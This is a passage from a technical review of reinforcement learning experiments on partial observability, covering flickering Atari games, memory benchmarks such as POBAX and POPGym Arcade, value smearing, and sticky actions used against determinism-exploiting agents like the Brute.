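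Zhu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, added the agent's actions to DRQN's input. Their action-specific deep recurrent Q-network (ADRQN) pairs each action with the screen that follows it and passes the pair to the LSTM. Each action is encoded as only 18 numbers, one for each joystick input, while the convolutional layers produce 3,136 numbers per screen. Joining the two directly worked poorly, so ADRQN first expands the action to 512 numbers with a small extra layer.

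ADRQN and DRQN were compared on five games. With full screens, ADRQN was no better than DRQN overall. With half the screens blank, ADRQN scored higher than DRQN in Frostbite (2,002.5 against 673.5), Chopper Command (1,608 against 1,090) and Pong (7 against 1.6). Its Frostbite score was close to the 2,290.5 it achieved with full screens.

Zhu and colleagues accept that the actions are redundant if the agent follows a fixed rule and the full history is available, because the actions can then be worked out from all the screens the agent has received. But training cuts the history into pieces of ten steps, and they argue that such a short piece is not enough to reconstruct the actions.

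They also repeated both transfer tests on Pong and Frostbite. All the agents trained on full screens declined sharply under flicker, though ADRQN declined least. When they trained with flicker and then restored the missing screens, scores in Pong rose for every design, as Hausknecht and Stone had found.

ADRQN's gains over DRQN are less certain than they look because they depend on how well DRQN performed when Zhu and colleagues ran it themselves. Their run scored 1.6 in Flickering Pong, far below the 12.1 that Hausknecht and Stone had reported. ADRQN scored 7, which is also below the original figure.

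### Tracking several possibilities at once

After three blank screens, the Pong ball may have bounced off the paddle or gone past it. A belief state represents this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each state the game might be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. Calculating it exactly requires the rules of the game, which a learning agent doesn't have.

In *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) had the agent learn and use an approximate model of the game. Their method, DVRL, represents the agent's belief about the current situation as 15 weighted guesses, called "particles", and updates them in four steps after each action.

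1. **Resample.** It copies particles in proportion to their weights, so poor guesses tend to die out.
2. **Advance.** It moves each particle forward using the action, the new screen and some randomness.
3. **Weigh.** It gives more weight to particles that explain the new screen well.
4. **Summarise.** A second recurrent network condenses the particles into one summary, from which the agent chooses its next action.

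Training rewards the network both for scoring points and for predicting screens. In flickering Chopper Command, scores fell when Igl and colleagues used a single particle, and also when they stopped rewarding the network for predicting screens.

The main test used ten games. The agent saw single images, each blanked with probability one half, and the emulator had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's action. DVRL significantly outscored a plain recurrent network in five games and lost narrowly in one. It scored 18.17 against 6.33 in Pong and −5.95 against −15.88 in Double Dunk. It had no advantage in Ms. Pac-Man (2,221 against 2,312), where its learned model was poor at tracking the ghosts and what the player had already eaten.

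Igl and colleagues also ran the games without the random repeats. The plain recurrent network then scored 19.3 in Flickering Pong, close to DVRL's 20.07, so blank screens alone did not cause its poor score with the repeats. In the other nine games, the repeats changed its score by no more than about 12%. The repeats may have mattered more in Pong because uncertainty about the paddle's movement makes each blank screen more harmful, or because the network had partly learned the timing of a predictable game, which the repeats would disrupt. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

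### Flicker with video in the background

Predicting whole screens is wasteful when most of the picture is irrelevant, though it is reasonable for Pong, where nearly everything on the screen matters. *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations* (Ma, Karkus and colleagues, 2020) keeps the particles but doesn't predict screens. Its method, DPFRL, uses a small network to score how well each particle fits the new screen. The network learns to do this only from the effect on the agent's play, so it can ignore anything that doesn't help.

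DPFRL beat DVRL significantly in five of the ten ordinary flickering games, but scored lower in Pong (15.40 against 18.17). To make the images harder, Ma and colleagues then replaced the black background with a video clip, using a new one for each episode, and tested the agents on clips that were not in the training set. Blanking a frame now hid the game's objects but left the video playing.

DPFRL scored 15.65 in Pong with the videos, about the same as without them. DVRL fell to −19.78, little better than random play, and the plain recurrent network scored 2.62. To find the cause, Ma and colleagues put screen prediction back into their own method, DPFRL, and changed nothing else. Its score fell to −20.21, which is strong evidence that modeling the video caused DVRL's low score.

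In some games, the videos lowered DPFRL's score sharply, from 8,086 to 1,566 in Chopper Command and from 3,940 to 683 in Beam Rider. The videos hide nothing that matters to the game, so these losses come from distraction rather than missing information. An agent that fails with flicker and video together may therefore have an adequate memory but be unable to pick out what to remember.

### The same test with very different results

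Later researchers used flickering games as a standard benchmark, but their results disagree. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2019) included a network that had no memory but received a stack of eight images, a comparison needed in light of the visibility calculation. This network scored 18.07 in Flickering Pong, while a standard LSTM that received one image at a time and trained over eight steps scored −20.25.

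Suau and colleagues argue that a standard LSTM has to use one summary both to choose the current action and to remember what will matter later. Their design separates these tasks. One part of the network processes the whole screen without memory, while a recurrent part receives only a selection from it. This design scored 20.07 in Pong and 83.10 in flickering Breakout, where the stack scored 26.57 and the LSTM scored 21.32.

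An analysis of the Breakout agent supports their account. The contents of its memory fell into four clusters, one for each diagonal direction the ball can travel. The part without memory tracked the number of bricks destroyed, which the agent can see whenever the screen is visible. In Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, however, the eight-image stack did slightly better than the new design.

In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to predict the next screen, then learned a policy from the network's summary of past inputs. They compared methods on ten flickering games after 2.5 million steps. DVRL had clearly won in its creators' tests, but here it scored below a DRQN in eight of the ten games.

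Flickering Pong appears in nearly all of this work, so it gives a rough check on how far the results depend on the experimenter.

| Experiment | Plain recurrent network | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and Stone | 12.1 | DQN: −9.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.6 | ADRQN: 7 |
| Igl and colleagues, no random repeats | 19.3 | DVRL: 20.1 |
| Igl and colleagues, random repeats | 6.3 | DVRL: 18.2 |
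| Suau and colleagues | −20.3 | Eight-image stack: 18.1; separated memory: 20.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | −7 | DVRL: −20; predictive summary: −2 |

The plain recurrent networks score from −20.3 to 19.3, almost the full range of possible scores in the game. They differ in learning algorithm, training time and settings, so the rows are not a fair comparison of designs. But the spread is wider than most of the gaps that these researchers attribute to a better kind of memory. A recurrent network may score low in this test only because its training failed. An agent that used a stack of eight images also played Flickering Pong well without recurrent memory.

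### Are four frames enough for ordinary Atari games?

Hausknecht and Stone introduced flicker because they could not identify any of the 49 games in the 2015 DQN work as partially observable given the last four frames. They judged this by inspecting the games, without measuring it, and the judgement is wrong if taken literally.

Montezuma's Revenge, one of the 49 games, has many rooms and shows one at a time. What the player has already done in other rooms affects what is worth doing next, but the last four frames may show only the current room. The on-screen score partly records those earlier actions because it rises when the player collects something, though a player could earn the same number of points in different rooms and end up with identical screens.

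Some games also keep counters that they do not display. When Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pill, the ghosts become vulnerable for a while, but the screen does not show exactly how much time is left. An agent that sees only a fifth of a second of play cannot reliably judge whether it has time to chase one more ghost.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, in many of the 49 games, little information that would change which action the agent should take stays hidden for long. This fits Ni and colleagues' judgement that the standard Atari games need minimal memory, and the nine-game comparison in which DRQN gained nothing overall. But DRQN was trained on only ten steps at a time, so it was badly equipped to learn what lay in another room. Its results show that a memory of under a second adds little to a stack of four frames, but they don't show what a longer memory could add.

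*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) introduced a recurrent agent called Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN (R2D2). It quadrupled the previous best result on the set of 57 Atari games and was the first agent to exceed human-level performance in 52 of them.

Part of the work was fixing a weakness in how recurrent agents learn from stored experience. An agent's network keeps changing after an episode is stored, so the summaries saved with that episode no longer quite match those the current network would produce. Kapturowski et al. studied this staleness and used their findings to derive a better training strategy.

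R2D2 showed that recurrence need not hurt an agent's performance in Atari. It is weaker evidence that the games require memory, because its reported gain over earlier agents also reflects differences in distributed training and in how it uses stored experience. To isolate the effect of memory, an experimenter would have to vary only how far back the agent can remember.

Some agents still stack frames, including Lintunen and Machado's 2026 agent. On current evidence, four frames are enough to play many Atari games well, but they do not make all of those games fully observable.

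### What blank screens can test

Blanking screens takes little effort, works in any game, and leaves the rules and the best possible score unchanged. If an agent's score barely drops, it can evidently manage without half of its screens. The natural explanation is that it combines earlier images with the current one, and evidence from inside the networks supports this in Pong and Breakout.

In a deterministic game, a high score may not reflect memory, since an open-loop policy would score exactly as well with every screen blank. A test of memory therefore needs some randomness in the game itself, such as the repeated actions that Igl and colleagues added. Blanking screens at random is not enough, because it changes only what the agent receives, not what happens in the game.

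Ma and colleagues describe flicker as "a simple form of partial observability", and the probabilities support this description. Each screen is blanked independently, so long blackouts are rare. The chance that the next ten screens are all blank is 1 in 1,024, and a blackout lasts two screens on average, or about 0.13 seconds. Slow-moving objects will hardly have changed position when they reappear. Wang and colleagues likewise judge a fixed stack of frames to be enough for their flickering version of Skittles.

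Flicker also makes missing information unusually easy to notice, because the whole screen goes blank. An ordinary screen from Montezuma's Revenge looks complete even when the agent has forgotten something important about another room. Since the blanks appear whatever the agent does, flicker can't test whether an agent will seek out information.

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a small grid world in which an invisible force drags the agent downwards as it tries to reach a cookie. A button switches the force off, but nothing on the screen shows whether the force is on. The best plan is to press the button first and remember doing so. One stored bit is enough for this, but a fixed stack eventually loses the event, as in the T-maze. Toro Icarte and colleagues got better results by letting the agent choose which observations to store. An agent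 playing Flickering Pong never has to make that choice, because the next visible screen shows the ball again.

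## Experiments that compare visible and hidden versions of the same game

When an agent with a recurrent network outscores one without it in a partly hidden game, memory is only one possible reason. The recurrent layer also makes the network bigger and affects how easily it trains, and both can change the score even when nothing is hidden. In Flickering Pong, for instance, scores differed hugely among plain recurrent networks, although all of them had a memory.

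To separate these effects, an experimenter needs the same game with and without the hidden information, but many studies include only one version. In *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have tested many memory-based agents only on fully visible tasks, such as frame-stacked Atari.

### Whether a game rewards memory

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, first ask whether a game is useful for testing memory. They call a game memory improvable if agents that receive more information about the state score higher than otherwise similar agents that receive less. An agent with memory that receives the more limited information should score between the two. If the two scores are the same, either the missing information hardly matters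 or something else is limiting the agents.

The main example is Battleship, described at three levels of observability. At the lowest, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. At the middle level, called perfect memory, it receives a grid of every hit and miss so far. At the highest, it also sees the ships.

In the POBAX benchmark, the board is 10 by 10 and holds four ships, which cover 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 squares. Each shot loses a point and sinking every ship earns 100, so an agent that sees the ships can finish in 14 shots with about 86 points. An agent relying on memory can't match that, because past shots don't reveal a ship that hasn't been hit yet. The middle level is therefore the fair target. Tao and colleagues set the ceiling at the average score of a program that uses the hits and misses to work out where the remaining ships probably are. Because the game blocks repeated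 shots, an agent doesn't need memory to avoid them. Memory helps mainly by keeping track of earlier hits, so that the agent can finish off a damaged ship.

POBAX includes Battleship, mazes, simulated robots and a survival game. Tao and colleagues tested three learning methods with memory, using 30 training runs for each, and all three scored between the floor and the ceiling. Results from an older benchmark, POPGym, had suggested that memory doesn't help in Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the two teams tuned and tested their agents.

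Tao and colleagues' results on simulated robots show most clearly why a control is needed. They hid either the positions or the velocities of the joints. More often than not, recurrent agents given only one of these beat memoryless agents given both, even though the extra information should be an advantage. This happened, for example, with the Ant and Walker robots when only positions were visible. Memory can recover a velocity from successive positions, but that should at best let the recurrent agent match the memoryless one. Its lead must come from something else, such as a network that happens to suit the task. In the final benchmark, the researchers therefore gave the fully informed agent a recurrent network too for two of the robot tasks.

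Network size and the number of parallel games also affect scores. Widening the network's hidden layers from 32 units to 256 raised scores for a Walker that received only velocities. In a maze, agents generally did better when they learned from 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 64, with the same total amount of play. Neither change reveals hidden information, but if two research groups chose different values, readers could mistake the resulting difference in scores for a difference in memory.

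### Ten games in matched pairs

POPGym Arcade, the set of ten small Atari-style games from Wang and colleagues, has a visible and a hidden version of every game. Both versions have the same rules, the same five controls and the same image size, so one network can play both. Unlike the original Atari games, these games start from random positions. In each hidden version, the past observations contain enough information to work out what is missing, so the best possible score is meant to be the same in both versions.

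Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, and one with none, at three difficulty levels and with five random seeds. Each network had a bypass around its memory, so that the agent could ignore the memory when it wasn't needed. Write *J* for an agent's average return. They define two quantities:

Observability Gap = *J*(with memory, visible) − *J*(with memory, hidden)

Memory Bias = *J*(with memory, visible) − *J*(without memory, visible)

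The Gap is what the agent loses when the game hides information. The Bias is the effect of adding the memory where the game hides nothing, so it captures everything else that comes with a memory, such as extra weights or harder training. Combining the two gives

*J*(with memory, hidden) = *J*(without memory, visible) + Bias − Gap.

A memory model can score badly in the hidden version of a game because it fails to recover the missing information, because it makes the agent worse at the game in general, or for both reasons.

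Two of the seven models, GDN and MinGRU, had nearly the same score even though their Gaps and Biases differed. Averaged over all the hidden games, GDN scored 0.469 and MinGRU scored 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. GDN's Gap was 0.090 smaller, and its Bias was 0.091 more negative. By the formula, GDN should score 0.091 − 0.090 = 0.001 lower, which matches the actual difference of 0.002 to within rounding. Wang and colleagues conclude that GDN is better at recovering the hidden state but has stronger side effects that lower its score.

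The scores for individual games support this only in part.

| Game | Memory | Visible | Hidden | Gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, hard | None | 0.95 | 0.31 | – | – |
| CartPole, hard | MinGRU | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| CartPole, hard | GDN | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Navigator, medium | None | 0.86 | −0.19 | – | – |
| Navigator, medium | MinGRU | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.12 |
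| Navigator, medium | GDN | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.13 | −1.28 |

A small Observability Gap, like a small generalisation gap, can result from bad play. In Navigator, where the player has to reach a treasure without stepping on explosives, GDN's Gap is smaller than MinGRU's only because GDN never learned to play the visible version. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, GDN played both versions well, so it did make up for the missing information.

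Even a competent agent can have a negative gap, scoring higher when information is hidden. In hard BattleShip, the agent with a Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), the memory model with the best overall return, scored 0.47 with everything visible and 0.60 with most of the board hidden. Hiding information can't improve the best possible play, so the difference must come from how the agent learned.

Averaged over the games, the Bias was negative for the memory models, so adding memory made agents worse at games where it wasn't needed. The simulated robots showed the opposite effect, as did some individual games in the Arcade. In hard NoisyPole, a version of CartPole with random disturbances, the LRU agent scored 0.97 with everything visible, while the agent without memory scored 0.70. The side effects of memory can evidently help or hurt depending on the task, so subtracting a standard amount can't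 correct for them.

Wang and colleagues also varied memory size in BattleShip and MineSweeper. Adding layers beyond a certain point tended to worsen the Bias, while enlarging the recurrent network's internal summary tended to shrink the Gap. Measuring both can therefore help a designer choose how to fix an agent that scores poorly.

Tao and colleagues' test for memory improvability can also be applied to the Arcade, and two of the ten games do badly on it. In Autoencode, where the player watches a sequence of cards and repeats it backwards, the agent without memory scored about 0.25 whether or not the cards stayed on the screen. In Tetris it scored the same in both versions at every difficulty level, always below zero. Five human volunteers averaged 0.79 in the easy visible version of Autoencode, so the game is playable, but testing agents that haven't learned it with the cards visible reveals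 little about how well they remember the cards.

### What a frame stack can recover

A fixed stack is enough only for Breakout and Skittles, the two hidden games with a constant reward memory length.

In hidden Breakout, the ball is visible on its way up and invisible on its way down. It bounces predictably, so an agent can work out where it will land from the last few images of it rising. In Skittles, the player dodges falling blocks, and the game draws each block with probability one half at each step. A block takes 11 steps to reach the player. The chance that it stays invisible the whole way is 1 in 2,048, but the chance that it is missing from any particular four images is 1 in 16. A long enough fixed stack of recent images can therefore solve Skittles, but the usual Atari stack of four is probably too short to do it well.

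In the other eight games, the useful information can be arbitrarily old.

- **Navigator** shows the treasure and the explosives only at the first step. After that, the agent sees just its own position.
- **BattleShip and MineSweeper** show the result of an earlier move only while the cursor is on that square.
- **CountRecall** asks how often a particular card has appeared so far.
- **Autoencode** asks for the whole sequence of cards in reverse.
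- **Tetris** makes each block invisible once it has landed.
- **CartPole and NoisyPole** show only speeds after the first step, so the agent has to add them up to know where the cart and pole are.

An agent's score doesn't depend only on whether it has the information needed for perfect play. The agent without memory lacked that information in the easy hidden version of CartPole but still scored 0.86. A transformer with a fixed window of past inputs has the information it needs in Breakout, but it scored −0.67 in the easy hidden version, well below the −0.01 of the agent without memory. The transformer also scored −0.58 with the ball visible, so it mostly had trouble learning the game itself.

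An agent may also receive past frames and not use them. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) examines this in a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Agents with stacked inputs had enough information to distinguish situations that produce the same observation, but at every setting tested, the part of the network that estimates future reward behaved as if it had no memory.

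### Value smearing

Wang and colleagues examined the internals of trained networks to find out how agents use earlier screens. They concentrated on the visible games because the right answer is known there. The current screen contains all the information the agent needs, so earlier screens should not affect its estimate of future return.

They measured how much the estimates would change if the pixels of an earlier screen changed slightly. Recall density turns this into a share. For the screen at time *t*,

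recall density(*t*) = sensitivity to screen *t* / total sensitivity to all screens so far,

where the sensitivity is the summed size of the gradients of the agent's estimates with respect to that screen's pixels. If an episode has three screens with sensitivities of 1, 1 and 2, their recall densities are 25%, 25% and 50%. For a visible game they should be 0%, 0% and 100%. Wang and colleagues then averaged over many episodes, rescaling each to the same length.

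In every visible game, screens from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial effect on the final estimates. This happened with every memory model, despite the bypass, and even when the screens showed little more than an empty board. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing, because the agent spreads credit for its future return over irrelevant past screens. They found the same pattern with other learning algorithms and when they trained an agent to predict only its next reward.

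Recall density measures the relative influence of different screens on an agent's estimates. Because the shares always add up to 1, it doesn't measure how strongly the estimates respond overall. Old screens could have a large share even if the estimates barely respond to any screen. Smearing can also be harmless in a game the agent has practised, because past and present screens usually go together, so an estimate that depends on both can still be correct. Errors are more likely when the past screens are unfamiliar but the present one is familiar.

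### One bad frame

Wang and colleagues recorded games played by trained agents, altered something early in each recording, and checked how the agents' later preferences changed.

In one test, Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past screen. This changed which action an LRU agent ranked highest many steps later. In CartPole, it could still change the choice after 50 and even 100 steps. A stack of four frames would have dropped the noisy screen after four decisions, but a recurrent network can carry its effects forward indefinitely. They call this recurrent state contamination.

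Noise might only confuse the layers that process images, so another test shuffled the first few screens of a recording without altering any of them. The agent could handle each image, and only the order was strange. Later preferences still changed for LRU agents in BattleShip and MineSweeper and for a transformer in CartPole. The fault therefore lies at least partly in the memory and isn't limited to recurrent networks.

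Because the tests replay recorded games, they measure changes in the agent's decisions, not lost points. Some of those changes may barely affect the score, since an agent's top two actions can be almost equally good. But in a game like CartPole, where one mistake leads to another, a persistent disturbance could plausibly make the agent lose.

Memory does not always help an agent generalise. The epistemic argument is a good reason to want memory on a new level, because the agent can learn from a wrong guess. But the agent's whole history on that level is unfamiliar. If its estimates depend on irrelevant parts of that history, memory can lead it to a wrong decision even when the current screen shows enough to make the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that such estimates may fail to generalise to new sequences of play, but they did not test agents on held-out levels, so this remains an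 inference from noisy and shuffled recordings. It is consistent with the behaviour of Zisselman and colleagues' recurrent agent, which apparently used its memory only to recognise its training mazes.

Wang and colleagues studied only model-free agents, which learn values or actions directly without learning to predict the game. They did not test language models. They note that predicting the next screen might provide a stronger training signal and prevent smearing, which they offer as one possible cause of the negative Memory Bias but have not proved. They warn against reading their results as a ranking of memory models. They compared models with recurrent summaries of the same size, and matching them by number of weights or training time could have changed the order.

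Smearing is harder to measure in hidden games because some of the past should matter, but nobody knows exactly how much. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025) addresses this with tasks in which the agent must repeat what it observed exactly 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps earlier. The information is no longer in view, but the correct distance to look back is known, so a measure of memory use can be checked against it.

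### Memory that never learns

If training a memory causes the trouble, one remedy is to leave it untrained. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tried this on the hidden versions of BattleShip, CountRecall, MineSweeper and Navigator. They froze the recurrent units at random weights and trained the rest of the network, including the layers that process the image and those that read the memory.

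| Memory | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 0.624 | 0.694 |
| GRU | 0.676 | 0.643 |

These are average returns over the four games, with five seeds. Freezing the memory made little difference for the GRU, a common recurrent network, and the frozen LRU did slightly better than the trained one. A random recurrent network still mixes each new input into its summary, so the summary retains traces of the past that later layers can use. In a separate test, an agent had to report a single bit after a delay. The frozen LRU did this perfectly over 256 steps and the trained one over 512, so training extended how long the memory lasted.

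For these four games, a good score in the hidden version doesn't show that the agent has learned what to remember, because it may only have learned to read a memory that keeps a bit of everything. Such a memory seems likely to cause smearing, but Wang, He and Jin compared returns only in the hidden games. Measuring the Gap, the Bias and the recall density of frozen networks would show whether freezing removes the side effects or just produces them with less computation.

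### Replacing what is out of date

Remembering everything is a poor strategy when old information becomes wrong. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) extends the T-maze into a chain of corridors. Each corridor begins with a new cue, left or right, that replaces the last one. An agent that guesses gets through ten corridors once in 1,024 attempts on average.

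The table gives success rates for ten corridors, either all five steps long or with random lengths of up to five steps.

| Memory | Fixed length | Random length |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Transformer (GTrXL) | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fast and Forgetful Memory, in which old information fades at set rates, performed perfectly when every corridor had the same length but was useless when the lengths varied. The agent had evidently learned to rely on regular timing. If the experimenters had used only fixed corridors, Fast and Forgetful Memory would have looked as good as the LSTM.

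Shchendrigin and colleagues think the LSTM did best because it learns when to forget. Their evidence is that a recurrent network without gates succeeded in far fewer conditions than the LSTM, and a GRU, which has simpler gates, fell in between.

The LSTM's advantage did not carry over to the other task, Color-Cubes, where the agent must find coloured cubes that sometimes jump to new positions. In the simplest version, with one cube and nothing to update, the LSTM agent succeeded 52% of the time, while agents with the other three types of memory always succeeded. With three cubes, every agent scored zero. Without a fully visible version of the same task for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the agents failed to update their memories or never learned to collect cubes.

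*ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up the same group published in October, combines an LSTM with ten separate memory slots, any of which the agent can overwrite in one step. The group trained agents on ten corridors of length 10 and tested them on longer ones without further training. ALER succeeded every time at length 30. The LSTM alone fell below 50% at length 20 and to zero at length 30, so its learned ability to replace old cues depended on the corridor lengths it had trained on.

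The follow-up also shows why failing a memory task isn't necessarily evidence of forgetting. In one task, a cue at the start tells the agent which of eight branches to take at the end. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, yet none of the eight agents, seven of them with memory, did better than 3%. The scoring explains how they could do worse than chance. A correct choice earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so a guess is worth 1/8 − 7/8 = −0.75 on average, while wandering until time runs out loses only 0.2 points. An agent that hasn't learned to read the cue therefore scores best by never choosing a branch, but then it gets no practice using what it remembers.

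## Experiments that add randomness to a fixed game

If a game always unfolds the same way, an agent can score by repeating moves that worked before, without using the screen. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding randomness while keeping the levels and rules the same.

### Why the games repeat exactly

Atari programmers tried to make their games unpredictable. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that many games took their "random" numbers from a fixed series, and the programmer had to write its starting value into the cartridge. The game moved one step along the series on every frame, even during the title screen. People took different amounts of time to start playing, so they began at different points in the series. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness.

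Neither trick works on a program, because it starts playing after the same number of frames every time. If it also repeats its actions, the game repeats too. Even the enemies in River Raid, which seem to move unpredictably, then make the same moves in every episode.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues tested how far an agent could get by exploiting a game's determinism. They used the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed for the purpose. It builds a tree of everything it has tried. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node represents one complete history of actions and the screens that followed. The Brute has no neural network and learns nothing about what is on the screen.

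1. **Replay.** From the root, the Brute takes the action with the highest recorded value at each node, which retraces the best sequence found so far.
2. **Deviate.** Occasionally it takes a random action instead. The more often it has visited a node, the less often it deviates there, so most changes come late in a well-practised sequence.
3. **Continue at random.** If the deviation leads somewhere new, no action there has a recorded value yet, so the Brute picks among them at random until the episode ends.
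4. **Update.** It works back from the last node to the root. The value of an action becomes the points it earned plus the best value recorded at the node it led to.

If deviating from the current action sequence raises the total score, the Brute follows the new sequence in the next episode. Otherwise it returns to the old one. In a deterministic game, one attempt is enough to value a sequence because the same actions always earn the same score. The value recorded at a node is therefore a lower limit on what the agent can achieve from there.

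The method is crude, but in an earlier comparison it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted a kind of randomness that would defeat the Brute without making the games harder for agents that respond to the screen. Their answer, sticky actions, has a single parameter, the stickiness ς. Let *a* be the action the agent has chosen and *A*ₜ₋₁ the action that the emulator executed on the previous frame. On frame *t* the emulator executes

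*A*ₜ = *a* with probability 1 − ς,
*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

The usual value of ς is 0.25. The emulator makes a new random draw on every frame, including the frames inside a frame skip.

Suppose an agent playing Breakout switches from "left" to "right". For the paddle to keep going left for exactly *k* more frames, the emulator must repeat the old action *k* times in a row and then execute the new one. The draws are independent, so

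*P*(delay = *k*) = ςᵏ(1 − ς) = 0.25ᵏ × 0.75.

| Delay in frames | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 or more | 0.4% |

The mean delay is ς/(1 − ς), or one third of a frame, which is less than 6 milliseconds. (The preprint by Machado and colleagues prints the formula as (1 − ς)ᵏς, with the two factors swapped. That would make the mean delay three frames, nine times too long. The published version has the order derived here.)

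Such a short delay would hardly bother a human player, but it ruins a long script. If a script changes action 50 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75⁵⁰, about 1 in 1.8 million. Many late changes do no harm, but one late jump can lose a life, and the script continues with the same actions whether or not the jump succeeded. An agent that responds to the screen can correct the error at its next decision.

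The agent can also try to cancel an action it has started. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, hopping over the edge loses a life. An agent heading for the edge can release the joystick early, and the old action will probably stop before the character jumps. Machado and colleagues contrast this with a random delay of fixed length, which would continue the old action even after the agent had let go.

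### What sticky actions hide

Sticky actions add a little partial observability, because what happens next depends partly on the last action the emulator executed, which the emulator does not report to the agent. Hausknecht and Stone had anticipated this difficulty, noting that reporting each change to the agent would complicate the interface, while omitting it might withhold important information.

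With a frame skip of four, little is hidden from the agent. The chance that the emulator is still executing the old action when the agent next decides is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256, so an agent that remembers its last choice nearly always knows which action the emulator is executing. The ordinary frame stack doesn't include that choice, but it usually shows the effect, such as the paddle's movement.

Blank screens remove that evidence, which may partly explain why random repeats hurt Igl and colleagues' plain recurrent network so much in Flickering Pong.

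### The Brute against two learners

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two agents that respond to the screen, DQN and a linear learner. The linear learner adds up weighted features of the picture, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs, instead of using a neural network. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, once without sticky actions and once with them. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

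| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | Linear, fixed | Linear, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

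Without sticky actions, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and about twice the score of either learner in Space Invaders. Adding sticky actions cut its score by 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. DQN's score fell by at most 11% in any game and rose slightly in two. The linear learner's score fell in every game, by as much as 19% in Space Invaders, so sticky actions may slightly lower the score even of an agent that responds to the screen.

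The Brute also trained with sticky actions, so it had the opportunity to adapt. It failed because the same actions now led to different screens, and each difference started a new branch of the tree. The Brute became very unlikely to return to any particular long history, so it could no longer build on what it had found.

DQN's results show that it can learn these games without relying on exact repetition. They do not show that a DQN trained on the fixed game avoids memorising, because the agent in the "sticky" column was trained separately under different conditions. To find out, an experimenter would have to train an agent on the fixed game and then test it with sticky actions, without further training.

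If an agent trained without sticky actions scores lower when they are added, it might have memorised timings, or the game might be harder with unreliable controls. Training a second agent with sticky actions from the start helps to separate these explanations. If the second agent reaches the first agent's original score, the game is not much harder, and the first agent's score fell because of what it had learned.

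The effect of added randomness also depends on the agent. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a widely used research framework, compared DQN with a stronger successor called Rainbow. Sticky actions typically lowered both agents' scores, although Rainbow's score rose in Space Invaders. Rainbow still outperformed DQN, so adding randomness may change algorithms' scores without changing their ranking.

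### Training without noise and testing with it

Hausknecht and Stone had already run a test of the second kind on agents produced by neuroevolution, which improves a population of neural networks by selection and mutation. They used two agents from earlier work. The memorising agent had evolved on fully deterministic games, and the randomised agent had evolved on the same games with a 0.5% chance that a random action would replace its own. The randomised agent scored lower on the deterministic games.

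They then tested both agents on 61 games with three kinds of noise. They reasoned that a good method should lower the memorising agent's scores without affecting the randomised agent's.

- **Random starts.** Each game began with between 0 and 499 frames of doing nothing. This changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall!, where it scored zero both times, but it also did considerable damage to the randomised agent.
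- **Random actions.** Replacing even 0.5% of actions was enough to derail the memorising agent.
- **Random repeats.** Repeating the last action now and then hurt the memorising agent just as much and had very little effect on the randomised one.

The third method became sticky actions. The evidence for preferring it is only suggestive, because it comes from one family of agents and each condition was run through the games only once. The randomised agent had also trained with random actions, which may have prepared it better for brief disturbances than for an unfamiliar starting position. Hausknecht and Stone also note that the method does not affect a policy that always presses the same button, because repeating its last action changes nothing.

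### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had used several other methods before sticky actions, and some remain in use. Machado and colleagues compared their strengths and weaknesses.

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open or distorts |
|---|---|---|
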